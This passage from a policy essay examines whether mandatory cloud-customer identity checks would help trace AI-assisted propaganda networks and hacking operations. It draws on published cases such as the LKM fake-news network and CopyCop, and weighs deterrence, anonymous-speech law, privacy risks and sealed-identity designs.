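The 8,913 articles used earlier to estimate the cost of generating propaganda come from an operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on or shared the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, and they were published under the names of invented reporters. Sometimes Claude turned the same story into opposite political arguments for different audiences.

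One operator ran all the sites, which looked like independent local newsrooms. The operator had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and served all the sites from one installation on shared hosting. An identifier for that installation connected the sites to one account. Another sign of the connection was that, on 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

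Anthropic could compare what its customer asked Claude to write with what appeared online, which neither a web host nor a newspaper could have done. Anthropic does not explain in its report which record linked the account to LKM. The simplest explanation is that the agency signed up under its own name. Anthropic says it banned the "organization associated with this activity," which would fit, but it could also have found the name in the prompts or on the sites.

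This operation is a stronger argument for a cloud customer register than Meliorator is. If LKM rented its web hosting from an American provider, the Commerce proposal would have required the provider to keep a record of the agency and its owners. That record would have mattered more if the agency had run an open-weight model on its own computer, because Anthropic would then have had no logs. Investigators could still have linked the 70 sites through their shared hosting, and the host's customer record would have been an obvious place to look next. They might not have been able to obtain it, however, because publishing slanted articles under invented names is not necessarily a crime.

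The client is harder to identify. Anthropic found signs that the work might serve one or more customers with a stake in the Congo-Rwanda conflict, but it could not confirm who had commissioned the articles and found no evidence that a government directed them. The company describes a heavy focus on Congo, and the vast majority of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks were tied to that country. However, only 318 of the articles, less than 4 percent, were about Congo. Anthropic also writes that the network changed its politics according to who was paying. That is plausible for an advertising agency, but the published evidence shows the changes in politics and not the payments. The agency also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, so it may have wanted popular websites where it could sell advertising, whether or not it had a political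 client.

Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) goes further than Anthropic's findings by describing LKM as serving clients with strong interests in the conflict. Neither publication includes a response from LKM. An invoice or contract could identify the client, if there was one. A cloud provider's list of beneficial owners would identify the client only if the client owned part of the agency.

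Without the developer's help, the network might have lasted much longer. Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, told Global Voices that he and his colleagues had not recognized its full extent. Congolese journalists struggle to get reliable electricity and internet, let alone paid analysis tools. Their government had little reason to investigate, because the articles about Congo typically supported its position. The government might also have used a customer register against genuine reporters. A Congolese court sentenced the journalist Stanis Bujakera in 2024 after his arrest for spreading false information.

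Few people seem to have read the 8,913 articles. Anthropic found little engagement from real audiences and put the operation in the second category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far influence operations spread. That category covers campaigns that appear on several platforms but don't spread beyond their own sites and accounts.

### CopyCop without a developer's logs

CopyCop is a network of fake news sites. Its operators have reportedly run open-weight models on their own servers, where no model developer could read their prompts. Researchers and journalists still linked the network to John Mark Dougan, an American former deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow in 2016, and linked him to Russian military intelligence.

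Investigators began with the websites. In May 2024 Recorded Future (2024), a security company, reported that CopyCop shared much of its technical infrastructure with DCWeekly, a disinformation site that Dougan ran. NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (2024) describes how an analyst at the company, which rates news sites, came across by chance what looked like a new Washington news outlet promoting Russian propaganda. She did not know that the man behind it had threatened her boss in a YouTube video six months earlier.

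In a follow-up that June, Recorded Future (2024) counted more than 1,000 invented journalists on the network's sites, which rewrote real news stories within 24 hours of publication. The company still only suspected that Dougan was one of the operators. Recorded Future (2025) lists Microsoft, Clemson University and France's VIGINUM among those whose later findings broadly agreed with its own. Anyone who looks carefully enough can find this kind of evidence, because a fake news site has to be public to be useful.

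Russian documents show that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, gave Dougan money, which the websites did not reveal. A European intelligence service obtained the documents, and Catherine Belton of the Washington Post described them in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (2024). The Post received more than 150 of them, mostly covering March 2021 to August 2024.

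According to the Sun Journal's copy of the article, some of the payments came after Dougan's sites had trouble using Western AI systems in the spring of 2024 and he needed another way to generate text and images. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* says the GRU reportedly helped pay for servers on which the network could run its own models. Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda* says the models it used included Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. If the documents are right, losing access to commercial models made the network more expensive to run but did not stop it. Recorded Future found at least 200 new CopyCop sites between January and September 2025.

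The case that Russia funded Dougan is strong, even though the public can't inspect most of the evidence. The intelligence service shared the documents to demonstrate Russian interference, so it presumably chose the ones that best supported that claim. But the US Treasury also found links between Dougan and the GRU, and the technical evidence about the sites does not depend on the documents. Dougan has long claimed to work independently of the Russian government.

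The Commerce proposal might not have covered Dougan, because it exempts American citizens, even those living in Moscow. It would have applied if a Russian organization had rented the servers. Some of CopyCop's websites apparently had American hosts, since Recorded Future reported changes at those hosts after the network was exposed in 2024.

The proposal could have recorded the customer behind the machine that generated the text if the GRU's money paid for a rented American server, but not if it paid for a server in Russia that the network owned. Investigators apparently never needed to find that machine, because they connected the websites to Dougan through external evidence, and the intelligence service's documents connected him to his paymaster.

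### An unproven employer and a disputed name

A model developer may be able to read every prompt and still not know for certain who its customer is. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described an operation it called "Data Center Bandwagon," in which people used a group of ChatGPT accounts to write social media posts against the construction of American data centers, posing as Americans from various backgrounds. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and the users connected through VPNs.

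OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely" originated in China, and that their users were likely on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government. The prompts are good evidence that the Americans were fictitious, but weaker evidence of the users' location, since people in Singapore and elsewhere also write in Simplified Chinese. OpenAI also depends on new data centers and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign, which is a reason to want more evidence about the employer but not a reason to think the posts were genuine.

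A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers would have added nothing in this case, because the cloud customer was OpenAI. A similar rule for model developers might have supplied a name, but the operators were already pretending to be outside China. Anthropic's trouble with thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that a determined company can also borrow or buy identities.

Companies sometimes dispute an attribution. In September 2026 Anthropic linked an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's developers had used Claude to build tools for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and running about a thousand fake X accounts. The developers also produced dossiers of invented accusations against an opposition politician. *Yapay Zekâ Destekli Psikolojik Operasyonlar*, a column in the Turkish newspaper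 Yeniçağ, reports that BBS denied the allegations and blamed a similarity of names.

A verified customer record would be more useful in this dispute than in any of the other propaganda cases. Two companies with similar names will normally have different addresses and owners, and a tax number, which Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect, would distinguish them even more clearly. Anthropic published the internet addresses of the platform's hosts, so police with a suitable case could ask the hosting companies who had rented the servers. A record containing only "BBS" and an email address would do little to identify the customer. But if the host had checked incorporation papers, its record could clear the Istanbul company or make its denial much harder to believe.

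The record still would not identify the client. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, but someone hoping to win his business could have made the request without his knowledge. The people behind the platform were pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, so they may have been looking for a government customer rather than already working for one.

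Developers also depend on outside information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to find and remove an account that produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project also independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic's logs showed that the operator had used Claude to write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, details that a cloud provider would not normally see. Such contracts are better evidence of what a sponsor wants than a payment card would be.

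### Hackers with American servers

The case for cloud identity checks is stronger in hacking. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who used Claude and ten rented Amazon servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other secrets that developers had left in the code. Inside a victim's systems, the criminal exposed the address of one of the rented servers. Anthropic published several of the criminal's aliases but not a real name.

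Police could already ask Amazon who had rented the machine at that server address, and would probably get a payment card and some login addresses. But the same criminal ran a shop for stolen payment cards, so the card on file might well belong to a victim. A checked passport would be more useful, if it was genuine. The developer's own records could be misleading too, because the hackers in this criminal group stole companies' access keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks. Tracing that key to an account would have led to the company it was stolen from.

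Hackers could use rented servers this way long before AI. The United States accuses two Chinese men of breaking into American computer systems. According to an FBI affidavit that the Justice Department (2025) published, one of them, Zhou Shuai, hid his identity behind servers from Vultr, an American cloud provider. The Vultr account was opened in July 2017 and was still being used to create servers in December 2024. Investigators connected a separate Namecheap account, registered under the name "Fork Latin," to a break-in at the US Treasury.

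The affidavit does not mention AI, but the Vultr account is almost exactly what the Commerce Department had in mind. A foreign customer rented small amounts of computing from an American company for more than seven years and used it to hide. An identity check in 2017 might have given the FBI the customer's name much earlier, but it might also have sent the customer to another provider or put a stranger's name on file. The FBI eventually identified Zhou anyway, and a grand jury indicted him in 2023, but the account was still in use more than a year later.

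### When finding the company is enough

For some harms, investigators can learn a lot without a customer's name. In 2026, researchers used public records to identify the infrastructure companies behind 88 websites hosting AI-made sexual images. Such records usually don't show who the customer is, and if a site delivers its pages through an intermediary, the public address may belong to the intermediary.

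Still, a victim who wants a sexual image removed needs to know whom to ask, and a host can take down a site without knowing who runs it. Removal may spare the victim further harm even if the person responsible is never found. A customer record becomes important later, if the victim wants to sue or the police want to make an arrest. Takedowns are less useful against a propagandist. Taking down one of LKM's sites would have left the other 69 and all the X accounts, and LKM could easily have republished the articles elsewhere.

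### The cases that nobody solved

The published accounts of the influence operations above don't show investigators using a verified cloud customer record to complete any step of the tracing. These accounts are weak evidence that investigators don't need such records, because published cases are mostly solved ones. An investigation that failed because a host had no genuine name on file would rarely lead to a published attribution, so solved cases tend to be ones in which investigators could manage without the record.

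The same bias favors cases that involve commercial models. Suppose 60 of 100 operations use a commercial model and 40 run their own. If investigators trace 30 of the first group and four of the second, 30 of the 34 published cases, or 88 percent, will involve a commercial model. A reader of those cases would think that developers' logs were available far more often than they were.

Anthropic warns that the cases in its report are not typical misuse, since it chose the most notable and novel ones. Yeniçağ's columnist is uncomfortable that the company investigates the abuse of its own product, because nobody knows what it missed. Governments also choose which cases to publish, and the Justice Department had a reason to publicize the Meliorator case once it had domains to seize. The cases missing from the public record may include many that a customer register would have solved. They probably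 also include those of the most careful operators, who would be the most likely to get a false name past an identity check.

The table compares the published cases, with the holder of each record in parentheses where it is known.

| Case | From the activity to the operator | From the operator to the sponsor | What a verified cloud record might have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meliorator | Email domains (X and the domain seller), then recovery accounts and a phone number (Google and other companies) | A tip (an unnamed US agency) | A name, if an American provider rented out the server and the documents were genuine |
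| LKM network | A shared deployment identifier and Claude logs (the developer); the record that named LKM is unpublished | Client unknown | The agency's name and owners, if it used an American host |
| CopyCop | Technical links between websites (public) | Russian documents (a European intelligence service) | Possibly nothing, since Dougan is an American citizen |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Prompts and account activity (OpenAI); the employer is only "likely" | Provincial-level government, also only "likely" | Nothing, since OpenAI was the cloud customer |
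| Malaysian platform | Claude logs and the operators' own documents (the developer); the company disputes the link | Client unknown | Evidence for or against the company's denial |
| Password theft from Amazon servers | An exposed server address (the victim and the developer); no real name published | No sponsor known | A name to replace what may be a stolen card |

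## The case for mandatory identification, premise by premise

The published cases can't settle whether governments should make cloud providers identify their customers, because they leave out most of the investigations that failed. Supporters of a mandate therefore have to rely partly on argument. In its strongest form, which draws on several proposals, the argument has six premises:

1. People who cause serious harm with AI depend on rented computers.
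2. Verified customer records would identify those people.
3. Identification leads to consequences for them.
4. The consequences deter or disrupt further harm.
5. No less intrusive measure works as well.
6. The gain outweighs the cost to everyone else.

All six premises have to hold for the same operator. A rule could be worthwhile against a commercial agency but achieve nothing against an intelligence service.

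The Cato Institute, which opposes most know-your-customer rules for AI, reconstructs the case for mandatory identification in eight steps. The case starts from a presumption that Americans may do business freely and decide for themselves which records to keep. To overcome this presumption, supporters must show that a certain class of transactions carries an unusual risk of crime, that other remedies are missing or inadequate, and that reducing the risk requires knowing more about the customer. Someone must also be able to detect precisely when such a transaction takes place, without collecting unnecessary information or misusing what they collect. Finally, detection must lead to enforcement, and enforcement must serve the common interest.

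Cato tests these steps on a hypothetical rule for AI developers. A developer would ask a business customer how many of its accounts would do cybersecurity work, obtain a description of that work and keep the customer's logs for at least 30 days. A cloud register of names is much simpler. The Commerce Department's proposal covered every foreign account, so Cato's objections about deciding which customers are doing risky work mostly don't apply to it. But a rule that covers everyone puts far more innocent people on file, which makes its burdens harder to defend.

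### Rented computers and their substitutes

An operator who wants to avoid an identity check can download a model and run it on their own hardware. How much they lose depends partly on how good downloadable (open-weight) models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to have matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

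A lag of three or four months is short, but few people could run such a model at home. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts that model at about three trillion parameters. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 49 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, listed at least 64 AI chips in its setup for K3. Smaller models do noticeably worse. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fit on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fit on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

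Most people who want to run the strongest open-weight model privately will therefore have to rent the machines. This supports the first premise for harms that require the strongest models, which may include some automated hacking, but not for propaganda. CopyCop reportedly used Llama 3, a model from 2024, and propagandists are unlikely to give up just because a stronger model would write slightly better articles.

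Operators can also rent from a foreign host. Egan and Heim worried that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues expected malicious customers to do the same. Recorded Future (2026) found that high-risk hosting networks such as Virtualine Technologies kept operating despite sanctions and police pressure, partly by changing their names quickly.

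Heim and colleagues discuss a possible remedy, a "club" of countries that would get advanced chips only if they supervised their cloud providers. Some evidence suggests that such pressure works on large customers. After the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, data centers in Asia had spare capacity and the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Zhipu needs many chips, while a propagandist needs only one or two, possibly of an older type that no export rule covers.

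Supporters have a better reply: a campaign needs more than a model. Even if Pavel generates his articles on a computer in his kitchen, he may rent a cheap server to publish them, and a rule that covered ordinary servers could catch him there. For propaganda, the first premise is therefore fairly plausible if it refers to rented computers in general, but weak if it refers to the computers that run the AI.

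### Whose name is in the record

Cato predicts that identity rules for AI would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". In its example, two people type the same prompt to map a computer network. One is testing a rural hospital's defenses, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The developer can tell them apart only by learning more about them, and the criminal will lie. This is a strong objection to using identity checks to prevent harm, but a weaker objection to using them to trace who caused it, which requires only a true name on file.

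Criminals can still hide their identities, however, by using other people's accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen login details for cloud accounts, often ones their owners no longer use. Someone who buys such an account can operate under the owner's verified identity. If governments made it harder to open new accounts under a false name, existing accounts would presumably become more valuable to criminals.

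Foreign operators can also hide behind American companies. Halcyon's *Command-and-Control Providers (C2P) Abuse Wyoming Shell Companies for Attack Infrastructure* (2023) summarizes Reuters reports on three cases in which companies registered in Wyoming supplied foreign hackers with servers. The Commerce proposal would have made such companies more useful to foreign operators, because it exempted Americans from verification. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) warned that extra requirements for foreigners would give malicious ones more reason to look American. This was a draft of the advisory committee's report, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited it against the Commerce proposal. A government could avoid this problem by checking everyone, but that would cost much more.

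The committee's doubts about whether identity checks would reduce abuse carry less weight than opponents suggest. The committee had not been briefed on any rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its doubts rested on the judgment of experts, some of them from companies that would have to pay for the checks. The committee's draft also describes attribution after an attack as "more attainable" than identifying a customer beforehand, though often slow and expensive.

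Supporters can reasonably claim that a register would let investigators identify some careless operators and get a lead on others, but not that it would identify most people who try to hide.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Even correctly identifying a customer may not lead to enforcement. Cato points out that an American subpoena has little force in many countries, and that enforcement agencies are already short of money and staff. It expects them to avoid the hardest cases and pursue startups that have made paperwork mistakes.

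An operator's expected penalty is the chance that investigators identify them, times the chance that authorities can then reach them, times the severity of the sanction. The table uses invented numbers to compare two operators, a commercial agency in a country that cooperates with investigators and an intelligence officer working from their own country.

| | Commercial agency | State officer |
|---|---|---|
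| Chance of identification without a KYC rule | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of identification with the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that authorities can reach them | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Cost of the sanction to them | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected penalty without the rule | $36,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected penalty with the rule | $60,000 | $5,000 |

If the agency earns $50,000 from the campaign, the rule turns a profitable job into a losing one. The officer's expected penalty rises by only $2,000, and he also has orders to follow and a salary to protect. Better identification does little to deter someone whom authorities have almost no chance of reaching. An indictment may still keep the officer from traveling to certain countries, but that is unlikely to worry his employer much.

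A rule could still affect states indirectly. Some hire agencies abroad, and those agencies would charge more or refuse the work if they expected to get caught. A state could use its own staff instead, but they might be less convincing when posing as local voters.

The calculation for the agency assumes that it has broken a law. If it has only published slanted articles under invented names, perhaps nobody can prosecute it, and the penalty is the business it loses once its clients read about it. Publicity doesn't require an extradition treaty, so the chance of reaching the agency is close to 1, but the loss may be smaller. If the loss is $40,000, the rule raises the expected penalty from $12,000 to $20,000, and the campaign is still profitable.

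Evasion limits deterrence further, because a rule can't raise an operator's expected costs by more than the cost of avoiding it. Suppose the agency could buy a $5,000 computer, use it for everything it would have done on a rented server, and keep its chance of identification at 0.3. Its total expected cost would then fall from $60,000 to $41,000, less than the $50,000 it earns.

An identification rule deters only people who think ahead, and they are also the most likely to avoid it by buying their own computers instead of renting them. A careless operator may give the provider a real name because they never considered that someone might investigate, in which case the rule helps to catch them but did not deter them. An unknown number of operators fall in between. They might know about the rule but lack the skill to avoid it, or need more computers than they can buy.

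### Uses of a name that need no punishment

A name can help stop a campaign even if nobody goes to court. For example, providers can use it to find the operator's other accounts. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could compare customers through private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. If Pavel used the same passport with two providers, both would learn of the match, while every other customer's details would stay private. This would fail if he used a different document with each provider. If he had stolen the passport, its real owner might lose a legitimate account, so providers should investigate before closing any account.

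A company can close linked accounts without verified names, though. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) explains that the company removes networks of fake accounts for their behavior, regardless of who is behind them, and keeps removing the accounts those networks create when they try to return. Meta can do this because it sees what the accounts post and how they work together. A cloud provider usually sees much less, so verified names would help it more.

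Names can also help the people an operation harms. A provider that has a design firm's working phone number can tell the firm that someone has taken over its server. If an exiled journalist learns that her anonymous critics work for a contractor of her home government, she can take precautions she might not take against ordinary trolls.

An accurate record can also clear people, and might clear a company that says it was accused because its name resembles another's. American law lets a provider release a customer's file without a subpoena if the customer consents, but the accused company's file would show only what it had rented from that provider. To prove that somebody else rented the server in question, the company would need the other customer's record, which the provider normally can't give to the police without legal process.

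### Less intrusive measures

Cato argues that governments should first try raising penalties, investing in enforcement agencies and helping potential victims improve their security. Cato is right that nobody has tested these measures well enough to show that they fall short, but a cloud register is also untested. Higher penalties alone wouldn't help much against the state officer. If his sanction rose tenfold to $10 million, his expected penalty would still be only $50,000, and he would have a 99.5 percent chance of paying nothing. Hiring more investigators is a better idea because they could improve the chances of both identifying and reaching offenders, without requiring innocent customers to hand over anything.

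Model developers, rather than cloud providers, could check identities. Developers can connect a customer to particular prompts, so their checks produce better evidence, but they miss anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. Even Cato accepts identity checks for the small group of partners who get early access to a developer's most capable systems. Such a check delays people who refuse it, but if open-weight models remain three or four months behind, they will soon be able to get a similarly capable model elsewhere, at least if they can afford the machines to run it.

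Identity checks by social networks would cover all three ways of running a propaganda campaign, including the one that uses a computer at home. They would also cost a propagandist more. Pavel needs one false identity to rent a server, but 300 to open 300 verified accounts. At an assumed price of $50 per identity, he would pay $15,000 instead of $50. But a large social network would have to check billions of people, nearly all of whom only want to talk to their friends, and South Korea's experience with real-name comments was discouraging. Under a more modest version, social networks would ask for identification only when several accounts seem to be working together. The operator could remain unnamed by abandoning the accounts, but the campaign would lose them.

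Marks that show which tool generated a text are even less intrusive, but they have the same gap as developers' checks, because an operator running an open-weight model can often leave them out.

Governments could also forgo new data collection and rely on preservation orders, which affect almost nobody except the customer under investigation. These orders work well for keeping evidence from disappearing, but they can't improve poor evidence, such as an invented name and a stolen card used at sign-up.

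The cloud industry prefers to monitor accounts for abuse. Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, argue that checking identity mainly at sign-up would cost a lot without reducing risk by a comparable amount. They want providers to manage risk for as long as an account exists, and to form a consortium to detect abuse together. Its members could use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared detection model on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model. Microsoft partly funded the report, and a working group mostly from cloud providers contributed to it, so its preference for the industry's own methods is unsurprising. Still, providers can learn things from months of monitoring an account that they can't learn from checking a customer's passport.

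Even so, the consortium would be poorly suited to tracing propaganda. Kelly and Saade acknowledge that malicious accounts may sit idle for long periods or behave normally, and a server that publishes fake news looks much like one that publishes real news. When a provider does detect and close a malicious account, it may still not know whose it was. Accounts sold through resellers are harder to trace because the reseller usually has the customer's details but can't see what the customer does, so the reseller and its supplier would have to combine what they know.

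Less intrusive measures can therefore be enough to find and stop many campaigns. None of them reliably identifies a person who runs an open-weight model on a rented server, so the fifth premise holds for that operator. A government that wants a register should be able to explain why identifying such people justifies the burden on all the other customers.

### Anonymous speech and its legal protection

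People have good reasons to speak about politics without giving their names, and American courts protect this. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Supporters of a cloud register can reply that it wouldn't ban anonymous publishing, because the public wouldn't see customers' names and the authorities would need legal process to get them. But McIntyre didn't have to identify herself to use a copying machine, and some people will keep quiet if they know their names are on file.

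US law gives such a file fairly little protection. *The AI Threat to Privacy* explains the third-party doctrine, under which people have little constitutional privacy in information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Although the Court later limited the doctrine for mobile phone locations, a subpoena is still generally enough to get a customer's name.

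Many state courts are stricter in civil lawsuits. Before unmasking an anonymous speaker, they usually require the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker and to produce some evidence for the claim. A cloud law could impose a similar test whenever a request for a customer's name concerns political speech. This would slow investigators down. Notice might also prompt a propagandist to destroy evidence, so a judge would sometimes have to allow it to be delayed.

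Foreigners have weaker protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and customers abroad are the ones the Commerce proposal would have covered. But their American readers do have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which people had to ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. A court might therefore still object to a cloud rule that kept many foreign publications from American readers.

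European law seems to allow registers more readily, if they are limited. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German law that made phone companies record the names of people who bought prepaid SIM cards. The court considered the interference with privacy fairly limited and relied on the law's safeguards. The decision suggests that the court could also uphold a register of server customers, though one that included their traffic or prompts would be much harder to defend.

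### Dissidents, journalists and people without papers

A register poses the greatest risk to people whose own governments want to find them. A reporter in a country that jails journalists may rent an American server because the local police can't search it. Under the Commerce proposal, she would have had to identify herself, while an American blogger would not. If she rented from a local reseller, that company would hold her details, and the local police could easily visit it.

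Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an American case in which the government tried to unmask a chatbot user who had told an undercover agent about his conversations with it. Although the case was criminal, the law firm sees a warning for anyone whose conversations a government might dislike. It argues that if a company can connect chats to an identity, a government can force it to do so, and that only systems that make the connection technically impossible offer lasting privacy. The firm underrates the protection that independent courts can give, but its advice is good for the reporter, who has no independent courts to turn to.

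Other governments may not trust an American register either. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a foreign-intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron about the privacy and trade-secret risks of the American plans, and suggest that AI developers could report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. Using this approach for a customer register would reassure a company in Germany but endanger the reporter, who wants to keep her file from her own government.

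Some people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Most of them are not trying to rent servers, but refugees, stateless people, and people whose governments have canceled their passports as a punishment may be. Providers could accept a reference from a recognized organization in place of official identification. A propagandist could then try to deceive that organization, so investigators would get a less reliable record.

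### Stolen files and small companies

A register of verified customers is a target for thieves. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, recounts how criminals bribed overseas support agents of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and obtained images of customers' identity documents along with contact details and account balances. Coinbase disclosed the theft in May 2025 and said it affected less than 1 percent of its monthly users. Geudens writes for a newsletter openly hostile to such rules, but the case supports his point, since encryption doesn't help much against an employee whose job includes looking at the files.

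Suppose a cloud provider has a million verified foreign customers and a 1 percent chance each year of a breach that exposes them all. On average, 10,000 people a year would have their documents exposed. If the register helped solve three influence operations a year, about 3,300 people would be exposed for each operation solved. A real provider might do much better or worse than these invented numbers. Deleting passport images after the check would make a breach less harmful, but it would also make the register less useful to investigators.

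Cato is more worried about records of what customers do. If developers had to keep descriptions of their customers' cybersecurity work, a thief could learn which companies had unrepaired weaknesses. Cato also expects researchers and journalists to stop asking legitimate questions about hacking if they know someone is recording their questions. These are good reasons to keep activity logs out of an identity rule, since a register of names alone would create less of either problem.

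Small companies would find the checks hardest to afford. Heim and colleagues agree with Cato on this and acknowledge that regulation could increase the power of the largest cloud companies. Kelly and Saade suggest that a large provider could run the checks for its resellers as a service. This would lower the resellers' costs, and if the large provider kept the names, investigators would not need to make a second request to a company abroad. But a reseller would have to show its customer list to a supplier that may also be its competitor.

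### Keeping the name sealed

Engineers can separate the identity check from the rental, so that the cloud provider never learns the customer's name. One way is to let a third party hold it:

1. The customer shows her passport to an identity service, such as a bank or a licensed company.
2. The service checks the passport and gives her a code.
3. The cloud provider confirms with the service that the code is genuine, and stores the code instead of her name.
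4. If investigators trace a crime to her server, they get the code from the provider with one legal order and her name from the service with another.

A thief who broke into the cloud provider would then find only codes. The reporter could choose an identity service in a country she trusted, but so could Pavel, and investigators would have to persuade that country to cooperate. If it accepted only requests for mutual legal assistance, the second order could take most of a year. The identity service would also become an attractive target, so engineers could encrypt the names and divide the key among three organizations, any two of which could open a file together. One corrupt employee could not open a file alone, but investigators would need two organizations to agree.

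Customers could also prove a fact about themselves without giving their names. A government or bank signs a digital credential that contains a person's details, and software on the person's phone uses it to prove one statement, such as that she is not on a sanctions list. The provider can verify the signature but doesn't see her other details. An EU regulation of 2024 requires member countries to offer digital identity wallets that let people disclose only selected details. The phone can also give each provider a different permanent pseudonym, so a provider could recognize a customer it had banned without knowing who she was.

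This works well for prevention, since it lets a provider refuse people from a prohibited group. It is nearly useless for attribution, because it leaves no name to find after a harm occurs. In a combined design, the phone would also send the provider an encrypted name and a proof that the name matches the signed credential. The provider couldn't read the name, but the holders of the key could decrypt it after a court order.

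| Design | What the provider holds | What investigators can get | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary register | Name and identity details | The name, with one request | Nothing extra |
| Identity service | A code | The name, with two requests | Time, and easy searches for repeated names |
| Proof of a fact | A proof and perhaps a pseudonym | Payment and login records | The name |
| Proof with a sealed name | A proof and an encrypted name | The name, if the key holders agree | Time, and any case in which they refuse |

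The combined design would protect the reporter better than an ordinary register while still giving investigators a way to identify a customer. It would need software that works across many countries, and rules about which countries' courts could authorize disclosing a name. It would not stop Pavel from paying Marta to sign up for him, in which case investigators who persuaded a court and then the key holders to open the file would find her name instead of his.
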